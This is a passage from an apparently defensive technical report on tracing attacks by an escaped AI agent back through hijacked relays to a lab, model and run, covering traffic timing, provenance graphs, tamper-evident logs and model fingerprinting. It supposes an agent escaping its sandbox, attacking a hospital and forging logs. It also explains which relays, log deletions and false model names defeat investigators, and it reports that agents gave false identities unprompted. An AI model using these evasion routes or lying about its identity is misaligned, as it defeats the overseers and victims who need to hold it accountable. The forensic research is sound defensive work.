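To see how much the tunnels contributed to the failures on mixed chains, the researchers removed every chain that used one, leaving about 4,900. With the new loss, ESPRESSO found more than 95 per cent of linked pairs in this set at a false positive rate below 0.00001, compared with 41 per cent when the tunnels were included. Mixing protocols is therefore not the main obstacle. However, these results come from a single tunnelling program, and another might poll at a different rate or leave more of the original timing intact.

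Polling is consistent with the theory of limited delays. If the workstation polls every five seconds, no command waits longer than that, and a long session should still show the same busy and quiet periods on both sides. ESPRESSO reads only the first 36 seconds of a flow, which may cover only a few polls. A detector that compared hours of traffic might recover some of these links if the session lasted long enough and few other sessions were active at the same times.

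A store-and-forward relay removes even the five-second limit. Suppose the lab's agent uploads a file of 200 commands to a public file-sharing service at two in the morning. At nine, a program on the university's workstation downloads the file and spends an hour carrying out the commands against the hospital. The lab's egress log contains one short upload, and the hospital's records contain an hour of traffic. The two never overlap, and their packet counts are unrelated. The mathematics above does not apply, because there are no two live flows to compare.

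A detector at the university also fails. The workstation opened both connections, one to the file-sharing service and one to the hospital, so both leave the site. Zhang and Paxson's detector discards pairs in which both connections are outbound.

Timing can still help a little, but only if the agent uses the store repeatedly. Suppose the hospital recorded six separate bursts of commands in a day, and investigators know that the workstation checks for new files every ten minutes. If a particular run sent the commands, it must have uploaded something in the ten minutes before each burst. An unrelated run that uploads to the same service about once an hour, at random times, would meet this condition for all six bursts about once in 76,000 cases. An unrelated run that uploads every ten minutes on average would meet it about 6 per cent of the time. If there was only one burst, about 15 per cent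 of unrelated runs that upload hourly would meet the condition by chance, so a lab with 1,000 such runs would have about 150 candidates.

The service that stores the file is better placed than a network observer to link its upload to its download. If the service keeps access logs, they may record which account uploaded the file, which address downloaded it, and when. The file itself connects the two events, however long it was stored. Investigators who find a store-and-forward relay therefore need to ask its operator for records before they expire, because packet times won't replace them.

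### Whether an agent has a rhythm

On live relays, an agent's pauses between tool calls might make its sessions easy to match. Suppose one run's pauses are spread evenly between 2 and 22 seconds, and jitter changes each by at most a tenth of a second. A pause from an unrelated run would match a given pause about one time in a hundred. If the pauses were independent, five in a row would match by chance about one time in ten billion.

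The pauses in two agents' activity may not be independent. The length of a pause depends partly on how much the model writes, and it may write similar amounts in two runs that reach the same stage of the same task. Agents that start together and run the same slow commands could also stay roughly in step. If a harness sends several tool calls at once, there are fewer pauses to compare.

Recognising an agent's traffic is harder without a second flow to compare it with. An agent's commands usually arrive whole instead of one keystroke at a time, but so do commands that come from an ordinary script or that a person pastes. An agent's pauses might distinguish it from a simple script, because they vary with what the model has just read and how long it reasons about it. However, a person who reads each result before pasting the next command also pauses for varying times.

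Identifying the model would be harder still. The victim sees only the total delay, which includes the model's writing time, any queue at the provider, the harness's work, the previous command's running time and the trip through the relays. The same model would pause for longer on a busy server than on an idle one, and its rhythm would change if the operator changed the hardware or how much the model reasons. Even a perfectly recognisable rhythm couldn't identify a run, because everyone who uses that model would share it.

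None of the relay experiments described here used an agent's traffic, so they don't settle any of this. A proper test would need to run several models on the same tasks, with different harnesses and providers and at different times of day, and compare them with people and ordinary scripts. It would also need to test the detector on models and servers that weren't in its training data, because learned timing patterns can go out of date within weeks, as DeepCorr's did on Tor.

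Even if an agent's commands have a distinctive timing pattern, the victim can observe it only if the hijacked machines forward each command immediately. A relay that polls for commands forwards them on its own schedule, so the model's pauses are lost. If the agent leaves a script to run on the workstation, the hospital records the script's pauses instead of the agent's.

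## Following cause and effect inside a hijacked machine

If a program on the university's workstation downloads a file of commands and uses them to attack the hospital an hour later, an investigator can't trace the attack back to the lab by packet timing. But the program must make a request to the workstation's operating system, known as a system call, whenever it reads a file, starts another program or opens a connection. If the workstation logs these calls, the investigator can use them to trace the hospital connection back to its cause, however long the pauses between steps.

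### From the attack back to its cause

A provenance graph shows how things on a machine affected one another. Its nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections. Each edge represents an event and points from cause to effect. When a process reads a file, the edge runs from the file to the process. When a process writes a file or starts another process, the edge runs from the first process to the file or the new process.

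Samuel King and Peter Chen built BackTracker in 2003 to search such graphs backwards from something suspicious. Suppose the agent entered the university's workstation through a remote-access service, and the hospital has reported an attack from the workstation at 2:07. The workstation's log contains eight events.

| Time | Event | Direction of effect | Kept in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The service receives data from the shop | shop connection → service | yes |
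| 2:01 | The service starts a command shell | service → shell | yes |
| 2:03 | The shell writes a script | shell → script | yes |
| 2:04 | A backup program reads the script | script → backup program | no |
| 2:05 | The shell starts a new process | shell → process | yes |
| 2:06 | The process reads the script | script → process | yes |
| 2:07 | The process sends data to the hospital | process → hospital connection | yes |
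| 2:09 | The process reads a staff member's document | document → process | no |

BackTracker reads the log from the last event to the first. It keeps only events that affected something already in the graph, and did so early enough to have helped cause the event being traced. It skips the 2:09 event, when the process read the document, because that was too late to have caused the connection at 2:07. The 2:07 event adds the process to the graph with a time limit of 2:07, so BackTracker considers only earlier events as possible causes of what the process did. The 2:06 event adds the script, and the 2:05 event adds the shell. BackTracker skips the backup program because it affected nothing in the graph. The three remaining events lead through the shell and the service to the connection from the shop.

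In *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, King, Mao and colleagues extended the tool to search forwards as well. A forward search from the shop's connection would include the backup program, which may now hold a copy of the script.

King and Chen tested BackTracker on a machine left open to attack as bait. In one case, the log for the day contained about 1.2 million events. The backward search reduced these to 9,825, still too many to read, and filtering left 28. The filters removed files that nothing had changed during the period, a few files that almost every login touches, and small helper programs that only return a result to the process that started them. Filtering can hide part of an intrusion if the intruder's route runs through one of the removed files.

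### When everything seems to depend on everything

The example was easy because the service had received data from only one connection. Suppose instead that one process of the service handled all 40 of the university's incoming flows that hour, and 30 of them had delivered data by 2:01. The log doesn't show which of the 30 made the service start the shell, so the graph has to include them all. Researchers call this dependency explosion. A process that runs for weeks appears to depend on everything it has read, and so does everything it writes.

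In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, Lee, Zhang and Xu staged an example in which a user clicked a link in a phishing email and the browser downloaded a malicious program. The user had visited 11 websites and received 14 emails in 29 minutes. The graph from an ordinary system-call log had 354 edges and showed 225 network connections into the browser, any of which could have delivered the program. Choosing the connection closest in time to when the browser wrote the file would have led to Google, because the browser wrote the file some time after fetching it.

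Their remedy, BEEP, splits a process into units of work. Long-running programs usually run in a loop, waiting for a request and then handling it. All 94 of the long-running Linux programs that Lee and colleagues examined work this way. BEEP finds these loops during training runs and modifies the program to mark each pass in the log. An output then depends only on what the program read during the same pass, or during another pass that handed it work. This cut the phishing graph from 354 edges to 23, and the smaller graph still led to the right email. Across three staged attacks, the graphs were about 41 times smaller on average, and the programs ran less than 1.4 per cent slower. At the university, BEEP would separate the shop's request from the other 29, but only if someone had modified the service before the attack.

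The logs were still large, at a few gigabytes a day. An owner who deletes old records to save space may lose the evidence of an intruder who stays hidden for months. *ProTracer* (Ma, Zhang and Xu, 2016) reduced the volume by tainting, which means attaching a label to data and passing it on to whatever the data affects. In the university's case, the unit of the service that handled the shop's request would get the label "shop". The shell, the script and the process that read the script would each inherit the label in turn. When that process contacted the hospital, the log entry would name the shop as a source.

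ProTracer writes to the log only when data reaches a disk or leaves the process through a connection, and it tracks everything else with labels. In tests lasting three months, it logged about 13 megabytes a day, less than 1.28 per cent of BEEP's log volume, with no loss of precision. It slowed servers by less than 7 per cent on average.

Other systems don't change the logging but rank the events in the finished graph. *NODOZE* (2019) scores chains of events by how unusual they are. On 364 security alerts at NEC Labs America, it consistently ranked true alerts above false ones, and its graphs were about a hundredth of the usual size. But unusual events are often harmless. In *Back-Propagating System Dependency Impact for Attack Investigation*, Fang, Gao and colleagues describe an attack whose graph had 3,273,769 edges, only 12 of which mattered. NODOZE still left 37,251 edges, partly because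 an ordinary search program had rarely run while NODOZE was learning what was normal.

Fang and colleagues' system, DepImpact, weighs each edge by its timing, the amount of data it carried and the number of other edges at its ends. It passes these weights back from the suspicious event to every possible entry point, then searches forwards from the entry points with the highest scores. It keeps only what appears in both the backward and forward searches. In the example, it isolated the 12 edges that mattered. Across the attacks tested, it reduced graphs of about a million edges to an average of about 234 without losing any critical edge. A determined investigator can manage a graph of that size, but many security teams want smaller ones. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) cites a survey in which technical managers preferred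 graphs of 10 to 100 edges.

### Joining the graphs of two machines

The university's graph ends at a connection from the shop. To go further back, the investigator must find the same connection in the shop's log. King and colleagues logged network traffic on every machine and matched the entries by the two addresses, the port numbers (which distinguish connections between the same two machines) and the sequence number in each packet. The matching entry at the shop identifies the process that sent the data. The investigator draws an edge from that process to the service at the university and continues the backward search on the shop's server.

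This join works even if the two clocks show different times. Suppose the shop's clock is seven minutes slow, so its log puts the 2:00 packet at 1:53. The search on the shop's server uses 1:53 as its time limit, and the order is still right because every event there was timed by the same slow clock. The matched entries also show the difference between the clocks, to within the packet's travel time.

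Synchronised clocks help when a log has less detail. Suppose the shop recorded only destinations and times, and its server contacted the university every ten seconds. If the clocks might differ by up to seven minutes in either direction, about 84 connections could be the one being traced, but there is usually only one candidate if the clocks agree to within a second.

In one test, King and colleagues released a worm on four web servers that were also handling ordinary traffic. The 20-minute log contained about 1.6 million events, while the joined graphs of the infected machines contained 251. To get from each machine to the next, the search followed the latest incoming packet received by the earliest process in the graph. This rule works for simple worms but can fail if an unrelated request arrives at the wrong moment.

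For a manual attack on a network of 12 machines, a separate intrusion detector picked out suspicious packets among those in the graph. The search traced the attack from the third machine back to the entry point, then forward to all five hijacked machines. It took less than 45 seconds and reduced two gigabytes of traffic and 814,262 logged objects to 19 packets and 420 objects.

Joining the histories of several machines can also make dependency explosion worse, because one busy server can link everyone who uses it. *HADES* (2024) limits this by dividing activity into login sessions, so that it doesn't automatically treat one user's actions on a server as a possible cause of another's.

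Unlike flow correlation, this method doesn't depend on packet timing, so it can follow scripts and other delayed attacks. Its main disadvantage, according to King and colleagues, is that every machine in the chain needs logging, and their system stopped at any machine without it. If the shop kept no records, the university would know the address and port from which the commands came, but not which process at the shop sent them or which connection had reached that process, so the lab could be behind any connection into the shop. Investigators would then have to use packet times, if anyone recorded them, or search for indicators in both the university's records and the lab's. A store-and-forward relay causes a similar break, because the workstation's graph shows the download but not who uploaded the file.

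Some causes leave no edge in any machine's dependency graph. King and Chen give the example of an intruder who steals a password in one session and uses it to log in later. BackTracker can trace later activity to the second login, but it can't connect that login to the theft, because the only link between them is the intruder's memory of the password. If the intruder is an AI agent, the lab's transcript may show that link, with the agent reading the password and later using it.

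### What the records prove after a takeover

The graph is only as reliable as the log. Ma and colleagues note that ProTracer, like most audit systems, depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system that carries out system calls, being uncompromised. An intruder who controls the kernel can therefore falsify both old and new log entries.

Suppose the agent gained full control of the university's workstation at 2:04. By then the workstation had correctly recorded the shop's connection, the shell and the script, but the agent could have changed those entries afterwards. How far investigators can still rely on them depends on how the university kept them.

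| How the log is kept | Entries from before 2:04 | Entries from after 2:04 |
|---|---|---|
| Only on the workstation | may be altered or missing | may be false or missing |
| Copied to another machine | reliable if the copy left before the takeover | may be false; the copy shows what the workstation sent |
| Written from below the operating system | reliable | reliable for network traffic, less so for which process caused it |
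| Forward-secure | any change is detectable, but deleted entries are lost | may be false |

The copy on another machine protects old entries as long as the agent doesn't take over that machine too. The delay before copying also matters a lot. If the workstation sends each entry within a second, the entries from 2:00 to 2:03 are safe. If it sends a batch every five minutes, the agent can delete the entries that show how it got in before the 2:05 batch leaves. If a workstation suddenly stops sending entries, investigators can also estimate roughly when the takeover happened.

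King and Chen ran the whole operating system inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and put the logger beneath it, in the software that runs the simulation. An intruder inside the virtual machine couldn't reach the logger or its files. On a very busy machine, this setup slowed the work by 9 per cent and produced 1.2 gigabytes of compressed log a day.

The logger still had to read the kernel's tables to identify which process had made a request, so an intruder who altered the kernel could act without BackTracker recording it correctly. The simulation software can still record every packet that leaves the machine, so it could confirm that the workstation contacted the hospital at 2:07 even if the kernel attributed the connection to the wrong process. King and Chen's setup could also replay the virtual machine's execution one instruction at a time, even after an intruder had taken over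 its operating system. Investigators could then examine the altered kernel as it ran. These methods require the owner to have set up the virtual machine and the recording before the attack.

A forward-secure log stays on the machine but makes changes to old entries detectable. Each entry carries a tag computed with a secret key, and the key changes after every entry:

tagᵢ = MAC(Kᵢ, entryᵢ), then Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ)

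The function MAC produces a valid tag only for someone who has the key. H is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but not feasible to reverse. The machine erases each key as soon as it has computed the next. If the agent takes over the machine at entry 500, it finds K₅₀₀ and can forge that entry and all later ones. But it can't work back to K₄₉₉, so it can't change entry 499 without leaving a wrong tag. An investigator who has kept the first key elsewhere can recompute all the others and check every tag.

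The agent can still delete entries. If entries 490 to 499 are missing and the log then continues, the investigator can see the gap. But if the agent deletes everything after entry 489, the log appears to have stopped there, unless another machine has a record of how many entries to expect. Keeping a copy elsewhere therefore helps, and a lab can protect its agents' transcripts in the same way.

With good copies, the university can prove that the shop's server reached the workstation at 2:00 and that a shell started a minute later. The hospital's records prove that the workstation attacked at 2:07. But the entries that connect the shell to the attack were written after the takeover, when the agent could have forged them. A second intruder on the same workstation could in principle have launched the attack. To rule this out, investigators need evidence that the agent couldn't have altered, such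 as packet times from the university's network or the commands in the lab's transcript.

### Finding a hijacked machine that nobody has reported

The university had a starting point because the hospital reported the attack. The shop may get no such report, so its owner may learn of the intrusion only if a detector finds something odd in the provenance graph. Most newer detectors learn what ordinary activity looks like on a machine and flag nodes that differ from it. Papers on them often report nearly perfect results, mostly on recordings of staged attacks from exercises run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

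Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, explain why those results mislead. Some evaluations count every node within two steps of an attack as malicious, including thousands of harmless files and processes. When the researchers checked the DARPA recordings by hand, they found only 41 to 123 malicious nodes in each. They also found that detectors gave very different results when retrained with identical settings. *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, one of the papers behind the article, concludes that the existing systems are not practical to deploy.

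They offered two detectors. Orthrus uses a neural network that learns from the structure of the graph over time. Velox considers only the text attached to each node, such as a file path or a command line, and performed about as well with much less computation. Both found every attack in one DARPA recording with few false alarms, though this may reflect the recordings as much as the detectors. Bilot and Pasquier cite a criticism from *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs* (Liu, Inam and colleagues, 2025) that the harmless activity in these recordings is partly artificial and the attacks are too conspicuous.

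*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, September 2026) showed how much the scoring rule alone can change a result. The detector ThreaTrace had raised 994 alarms among 357,173 nodes, with a reported precision of 93.8 per cent, but that scoring counted attack nodes near an alarm as detected. Only seven of the alarms were for nodes on ThreaTrace's own list of 12,852 attack nodes, whereas 994 nodes chosen at random would have included about 36. On Orthrus's much shorter list of 46 attack nodes, nine alarms were correct, about 70 times as many as expected by chance. Moon and colleagues don't say which list is right.

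They also found that the released code of four systems, including Orthrus and Velox, used the correct answers for the test data when choosing a checkpoint, a threshold or a set of models. When they instead took the last checkpoint for four versions of the detectors, the main score fell by 0.16 to 0.33, though the ranking of the detectors didn't change. This score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding every attack with few false alarms. A defect in Velox's released code had also given it information about how many edges each node had, so its success doesn't show that text alone is enough.

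A relay's owner would also have trouble setting the alarm threshold. Several detectors flag any node that scores higher than anything recorded during a period assumed to be harmless. With less data from that period, the highest score tends to be lower, so ordinary nodes exceed it more often. In one test by Moon and colleagues, using only a sample of the harmless data raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464.

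Researchers have responded to the criticism by trying to standardise the tests. *PIDSMaker* (2026) puts eight detectors into one framework with the same data preparation and labels. In response, *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) argues that Orthrus's labels are incomplete because they omit attacks described in DARPA's official reports, including one that began with a phishing email. Its corrected labels add nodes that several existing detectors had already flagged. The paper treats this as support for the corrections, but detectors trained on the same recordings could share the same mistakes. Moon and colleagues add that, even with common labels, two precision figures are comparable only if they use the same scoring rule.

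Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, retested several detectors on four DARPA recordings. They excluded known recording errors and used no data from the test period for tuning. They also tested a simple list of the program names and file paths seen during training, flagging anything not on it. The list matched or beat the learned detectors on important measures of alarm quality, but it can't flag an intruder who uses only programs and files already familiar on the machine. The team's own neural network clearly beat the other learned detectors on the one recording with richer descriptions of programs and files, so more complex models may help when the log contains enough detail.

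Guerra and colleagues also distinguish detecting an attack from helping someone investigate it. Several detectors flagged part of an attack but identified too few of the processes involved to show what had happened. For the shop's owner, one correct alarm may be enough, because a backward search can start from it.

These detectors' performance at a real company is harder to predict. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, in *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026), compared DARPA's recordings with industrial data and found that companies have more varied log sources, face stronger attackers and have more complicated ordinary activity. The DARPA recordings also predate AI agents, so researchers can't use them to measure how often a detector would notice one. Moon and colleagues' audit doesn't cover matching events across machines or attacks on the logging system, and an investigator tracing a chain of hijacked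 relays has to deal with both.

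## Getting from a machine to a model

If investigators trace the attack on the hospital back to the first machine in the chain, they still have to establish whether an AI gave the commands and, if so, which model and which run. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions may be useless for another. The style of the commands may suggest an AI without suggesting which one, and a credential may point to a run even though a researcher typed the commands.

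### Records of a single run

The strongest evidence is the provider's record of the tool call. The provider is whoever runs the model, which may be the lab itself. Suppose the hospital logged a database query at 2:07, and the provider recorded a model producing an identical query a moment earlier. If the provider also recorded the checkpoint and the run, investigators can answer all three questions from this match.

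A match is stronger evidence when the command is unusual. Thousands of runs might include a command to look up a machine's user name in the same minute, but hardly any would produce a query containing the hospital's hostname and a password stolen ten minutes before. Investigators can also check the results, because the harness sends each one back to the model. The provider's next record should therefore contain the rows that the hospital's database returned.

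The same text can get into a provider's records in other ways. If the hospital's staff paste their logs into a chatbot and ask what happened, the chatbot's provider will have every command from the attack, but recorded as input and at a later time. A model may also have produced a command that its harness blocked, while somebody else ran a copy of it. Process records on the first machine can help rule this out, because they show which program opened the connection.

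A credential issued to one run is the next best evidence. Suppose the lab gives each run its own key for the proxy that handles outgoing traffic, and the egress log shows run 614's key on the connection to the shop. Run 614 is then the obvious suspect, but another run could have copied its key, or a researcher could have typed the commands after logging in to the sandbox. The key also doesn't identify the model unless the lab recorded which checkpoint run 614 used.

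### Accounts and infrastructure

Accounts, bills, rented servers and harness files usually lead to an operator and sometimes to a model. In July 2026 Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a campaign by a Chinese-speaking hacker who ran the model DeepSeek through an open-source harness called Hermes Agent. The hacker directed the agent through the messaging service Telegram, and the agent looked for targets and started attacks by itself. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) explain in *Say Shibboleth* that Unit 42 could identify both the model and the harness because the hacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. Paganini (2026) writes in *AI Runs the Hack* that the researchers saw the campaign only because of this mistake.

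The hacker had also configured several other models, including Qwen. Cybersecurity Dive reports limited use of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. A configuration file shows which models the hacker could use, and a bill shows which ones the hacker paid for, but neither shows which model produced a particular command.

A session log can identify the model, but only by the name under which a service offered it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Is Behind the Harness?* that a provider, or an intermediary that forwards requests to providers, can silently substitute another model. The account used to access the model may also be stolen.

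### Signs that an AI acted

If none of these records survive, investigators have only the commands. In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark (2026) tries to show from commands alone that an AI carried out an intrusion that the security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026. The intruder broke into an online programming notebook, stole cloud credentials from it and used them to fetch an SSH key. The intruder then used the key to open eight short sessions on a gateway server and copy an internal database within 113 seconds. Clark concludes from four observations that a language model was composing the commands as it went.

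| What Sysdig recorded | Clark's explanation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder requested six database tables by name, although nothing on the server identified the application | An agent guessed the names from similar applications | The names came from a list of tables that the intruder had just requested |
| A comment in Chinese, meaning "See what else we can do", came before one block of commands | An agent's planning leaked into its commands | A person wrote it, or planted it to mislead |
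| The commands put separators between results, cut long output short and discarded error messages | The output was meant for a model, which can read only a limited amount | A person wrote a tidy script |
| Later commands used a password and file locations found by earlier ones | An agent read each result before choosing its next step | A script extracted the values, or a person read them |

Clark accepts that a well-written human script could show any one of the formatting habits, and that a complex enough script could reuse its own results. Clark's argument depends on finding all of these signs together in a short session against an unfamiliar target.

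The evidence about the tables is hard to assess. The intruder asked for a list of tables eight seconds before requesting the first one, which would explain how it knew the names without guessing. But the command for that list, as printed in the report, has misplaced quotation marks that would have made it fail. If it did fail, the intruder probably guessed the names.

Clark argues that a human did not type the commands, partly because they came so fast, but the report's timing figures conflict. It describes one block of commands every ten seconds and, a few sentences later, a "sub-second cadence". The five commands it prints with times are 8 to 22 seconds apart, slow enough for a person to paste in prepared blocks. The report also says the attack took less than an hour, although its timeline covers nearly 69 minutes.

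A person could also have asked a chatbot for each block of commands and pasted it in, which would produce most of the same signs, including the formatting. In that case, an AI would have written the commands, but a person would have decided whether to run them. An autonomous agent is still a plausible explanation, and probably the simplest. But Clark doesn't report how often human sessions show the same signs, so there is no false positive rate to calculate a probability from. The report doesn't name a model.

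Sometimes the intruder claims to have used AI. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which the attacker said during negotiations that frontier AI models had done the work. The claim may be true, but an extortionist also benefits from seeming formidable.

### Recognising a model by its output

Models differ in how they write and work, and several groups have trained software to recognise these differences. They are easiest to recognise in conversation. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, had one chatbot hold ordinary conversations with six models, then trained a classifier on the models' word choice, punctuation and reply length.

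Two other studies used programming tasks. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) considered only the order in which agents searched, edited and tested code. Wang and colleagues gave 24 models six small tasks and took 272 measurements of how each model worked. In one task, a test failed once for a temporary reason, and they recorded whether the model investigated or just tried again.

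An intruder won't normally chat with its victim or do tasks the victim sets, so Pasquini and colleagues built bait servers that offer something an intruder would want, such as a key for installing software. To get it, an agent has to state which model it is and, on two of the servers, write a few short texts, such as a note on how to undo a change. The table compares the results.

| Study | Material | Candidates | Correctly identified |
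|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues | a few turns of conversation | 6 models | 98% |
| Wang and colleagues | complete records of six coding tasks | 24 models | 91–99% |
| Oderinwale | order of actions in coding tasks | 10 agents | 86% |
| Pasquini and colleagues | the model names that agents gave | 15 models | 84–90% |
| Pasquini and colleagues | the texts that agents wrote | 15 models | 36–54% |
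| Pasquini and colleagues | names, or texts if no usable name | 15 models | 90–92% |

Identifying the model from the texts alone was much more accurate than guessing, which would be right about 7 per cent of the time, but it often gave the wrong model. The correct model was among the top three candidates in 54 to 78 per cent of runs.

Most of the accuracy came from agents giving their own names, and even cooperative agents were unreliable about this. In 32 per cent of runs, an agent gave at least one false name although nobody had told it to lie. Thirteen of the 15 models claimed at some point to be the same retired version of Claude. Pasquini and colleagues listed the names that models often gave falsely and accepted the first plausible name not on the list, which raised accuracy from 76 to 89 per cent.

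The hospital's logs would contain commands but no forms or conversation. The closest test is of Trace, a system by Ediga and Chattopadhyay that identifies models from the shell commands they run on a bait server. Pasquini and colleagues report that it identified the right model family in 98 per cent of sessions. However, it chose among only seven models, each from a different family, and all of them faced the same scenario.

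### What happens when conditions change

Accuracy falls when an agent does something the classifier hasn't seen before. On one of the bait servers, the classifier identified the right model from the texts in 45 per cent of runs under familiar conditions, 41 per cent with an unfamiliar harness and 36 per cent with an unfamiliar task. On the other server, neither change lowered accuracy by more than three percentage points.

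The harness matters more when the evidence is a sequence of actions. Oderinwale measured how differently two agents divide their time among actions, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.533 for the same model in two harnesses, slightly more than the 0.518 between generations of one model family. Only one model appeared in two harnesses, and one of those harnesses follows a fixed procedure, so the typical effect may be smaller. Wang and colleagues built separate reference data for each harness and didn't test unknown harnesses.

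A method can also work perfectly on the models used to develop it and then fail on new ones. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested whether two services run models from the same family by comparing how many tokens (fragments of words) each counts in the same prompts. The test made no mistakes during development, but it could be applied to only half of the cases held back for the final check, and among those it recognised only half of the related pairs.

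The correct model may not be among the candidates. Wang and colleagues tested this by leaving some models out of the reference data and letting the system answer "unknown". With one harness, it correctly named 73 per cent of the listed models and wrongly gave a listed name to 12 per cent of the unlisted ones. At those rates, at least one in seven of the names it gives will be wrong if the responsible model is listed in half of cases, and about 60 per cent will be wrong if it is listed in only one case in ten. The base rate therefore matters as much here as in traffic matching, and an investigator rarely knows it.

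Identifying the harness is a separate problem. Pasquini and colleagues picked the correct harness out of four in 92 per cent of runs, using clues such as how long it lets a slow command run and whether it hides passwords from the model. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) uses encrypted connections, web requests and browser behaviour to recognise agents that browse the web. It tested three open-source agents with the same model so that any differences came from the software. Recognising a harness can link two attacks, but it gives little evidence of which model was used, because the operator can run the same harness with a different one.

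### Customers, copies and mixtures

Even a certain identification would leave 10,000 suspects if that many customers were using the model that night.

One possible clue is the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, analysed 288,000 responses and found that the choice of system prompt explained 24.4 per cent of the variation. When the model stayed the same, a genuine match between system prompts scored above a false one 87.6 per cent of the time. At that rate, among 10,000 customers, about 1,240 innocent ones would score above the guilty one. If the operator had switched models between the two samples, the rate would fall to an average of 72.5 per cent.

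Matching is more accurate with more conversations from each agent. White and colleagues compared agents that used the same model with different system prompts. The chance that a genuine match scored above a false one rose from 77 per cent with one conversation from each agent to 94 per cent with 50. Among 10,000 customers, about 570 innocent ones would still score above the guilty one. The method could help to link two attacks on the hospital, but to find the customer, the provider would do better to search its records for the hospital's hostname.

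A model trained on another model's work can pick up its habits. One agent in Oderinwale's study used a version of Qwen that its developers had trained on recorded work by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the scale above, the two were only 0.25 apart, about half the distance between other pairs. An investigator who relied on style could therefore blame Claude for something a Qwen model did, even if nobody had meant to mislead anyone. Anthropic might have no record of the attack, since the Qwen model could run anywhere.

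If an operation uses several models, more than one attribution may be correct. One model might plan the attack while another writes the commands, or an operator might switch models halfway through. A classifier that averages over the whole session could pick either model, or a third that resembles the mixture. Wang and colleagues assumed one model per sample and left mixed cases for later work. Investigators who have session logs can attribute each command separately.

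### Deliberate imitation

An operator can tell an agent to give a false name. When Pasquini and colleagues did this with six models, the agents gave the false name in 92 per cent of runs. The accuracy of the researchers' combined method fell to 8 per cent, because it accepts any plausible name. The classifier still identified the right model from the agents' writing in 77 per cent of these runs, compared with 81 per cent without the instruction to lie. This was an easier test than the earlier one, because the classifier had already seen these models do the same task in the same harnesses.

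The researchers suggest ignoring any claimed name for which they have no writing samples and identifying the model by its writing style instead. This raised accuracy from 8 to 79 per cent. However, all three false names in the experiment belonged to models outside the reference data, so this rule caught every lie. It would miss an agent that claimed to be another model in that data. Investigators could instead compare the claimed name with the writing style in every case and treat a mismatch as a warning.

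Style can be disguised too. When White and colleagues had another model paraphrase every reply, the score for matching two conversations fell by ten percentage points, though comparing ten pairs of conversations brought it back to 94 per cent. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) show that a provider can train a weaker model to pass as a stronger one in identity checks. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a small adjustment can't make the weaker model match the stronger one on every input. More varied tests should therefore make imitation harder, but a victim's logs contain only what the intruder happened to do.

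One model can imitate another, which can direct suspicion at an innocent company. An agent's resemblance to a company's model is therefore a better reason to check that company's records than to accuse it. If the records are complete and contain no run matching the agent's activity, the resemblance is weak evidence.

### Open weights on private hardware

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware is also its provider, so no outside company holds a record of the tool calls. The model's developer may not know this copy exists. If they rent the hardware instead, the cloud company may be able to identify the customer and the hours of use, but it may not have the prompts or replies.

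Investigators who obtain the machine can compare hashes of its weight files with those of published models. A match shows that the model was on the machine, and the harness's session logs may show that the model gave the commands. If the operator has fine-tuned the model (trained it further), the hashes may no longer match.

If the prompts survive, investigators can also give them to the suspected model and check whether it produces the same commands. Many harnesses have the model choose its words partly at random, so even the right model may respond differently. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) found in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* that the software and hardware running a model also introduce tiny numerical differences, which can change the text it produces. A failed replay on other equipment therefore doesn't rule out the model.

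Wimbauer and colleagues use the same differences to identify the software and type of hardware from a model's responses. Their method could show whether a seized machine is consistent with recorded output, but many other people may own the same equipment.

Without the machine, investigators may have to guess the model from its style. If a search of every major provider's records finds nothing, the agent may have used an open-weight model, or its provider may have deleted the records.

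### Identifiers and signed requests

Agents could instead carry identification. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, its own identifier and making information about that instance available to those who interact with it. The identifier could lead investigators to the developer, the operator or the particular run.

A plain identifier proves little because any program can copy it, but a digital signature is harder to fake. The agent's operator keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The operator's software uses the private key to sign the details of a request, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, specifies how to do this for web requests. Web Bot Auth, a proposal that builds on this standard, lets a website look up the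 public keys of the companies whose automated programs visit the site.

Suppose the lab's proxy signs each outgoing web request along with the destination, the time and the run's identifier. If a shop receives a request with a valid signature for run 614 at 1:58, it knows that someone with the lab's key signed that request for that destination. Changing the run number or destination would make the signature invalid. Someone who stole the key could still sign false requests, and the signature doesn't show whether a model or a person in the sandbox wrote the request. The lab should keep the key outside the sandbox so that the agent can't sign with another run's number.

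This works well for an agent that uses the shop's website normally. The shop can block the agent, limit it or complain to the lab with proof of where the request came from. The method also works if an agent misbehaves while its traffic still passes through the proxy. But an agent that finds another way out of the sandbox sends unsigned requests.

Once the agent has hijacked the shop's server, that server opens a new connection to the university, which won't carry the lab's signature unless the server forwards it. The new connection may be an SSH login, which has no place for a web request's signature. Even if the server did forward the original signature, it would cover a request to the shop and wouldn't authenticate the commands to the university or the hospital.

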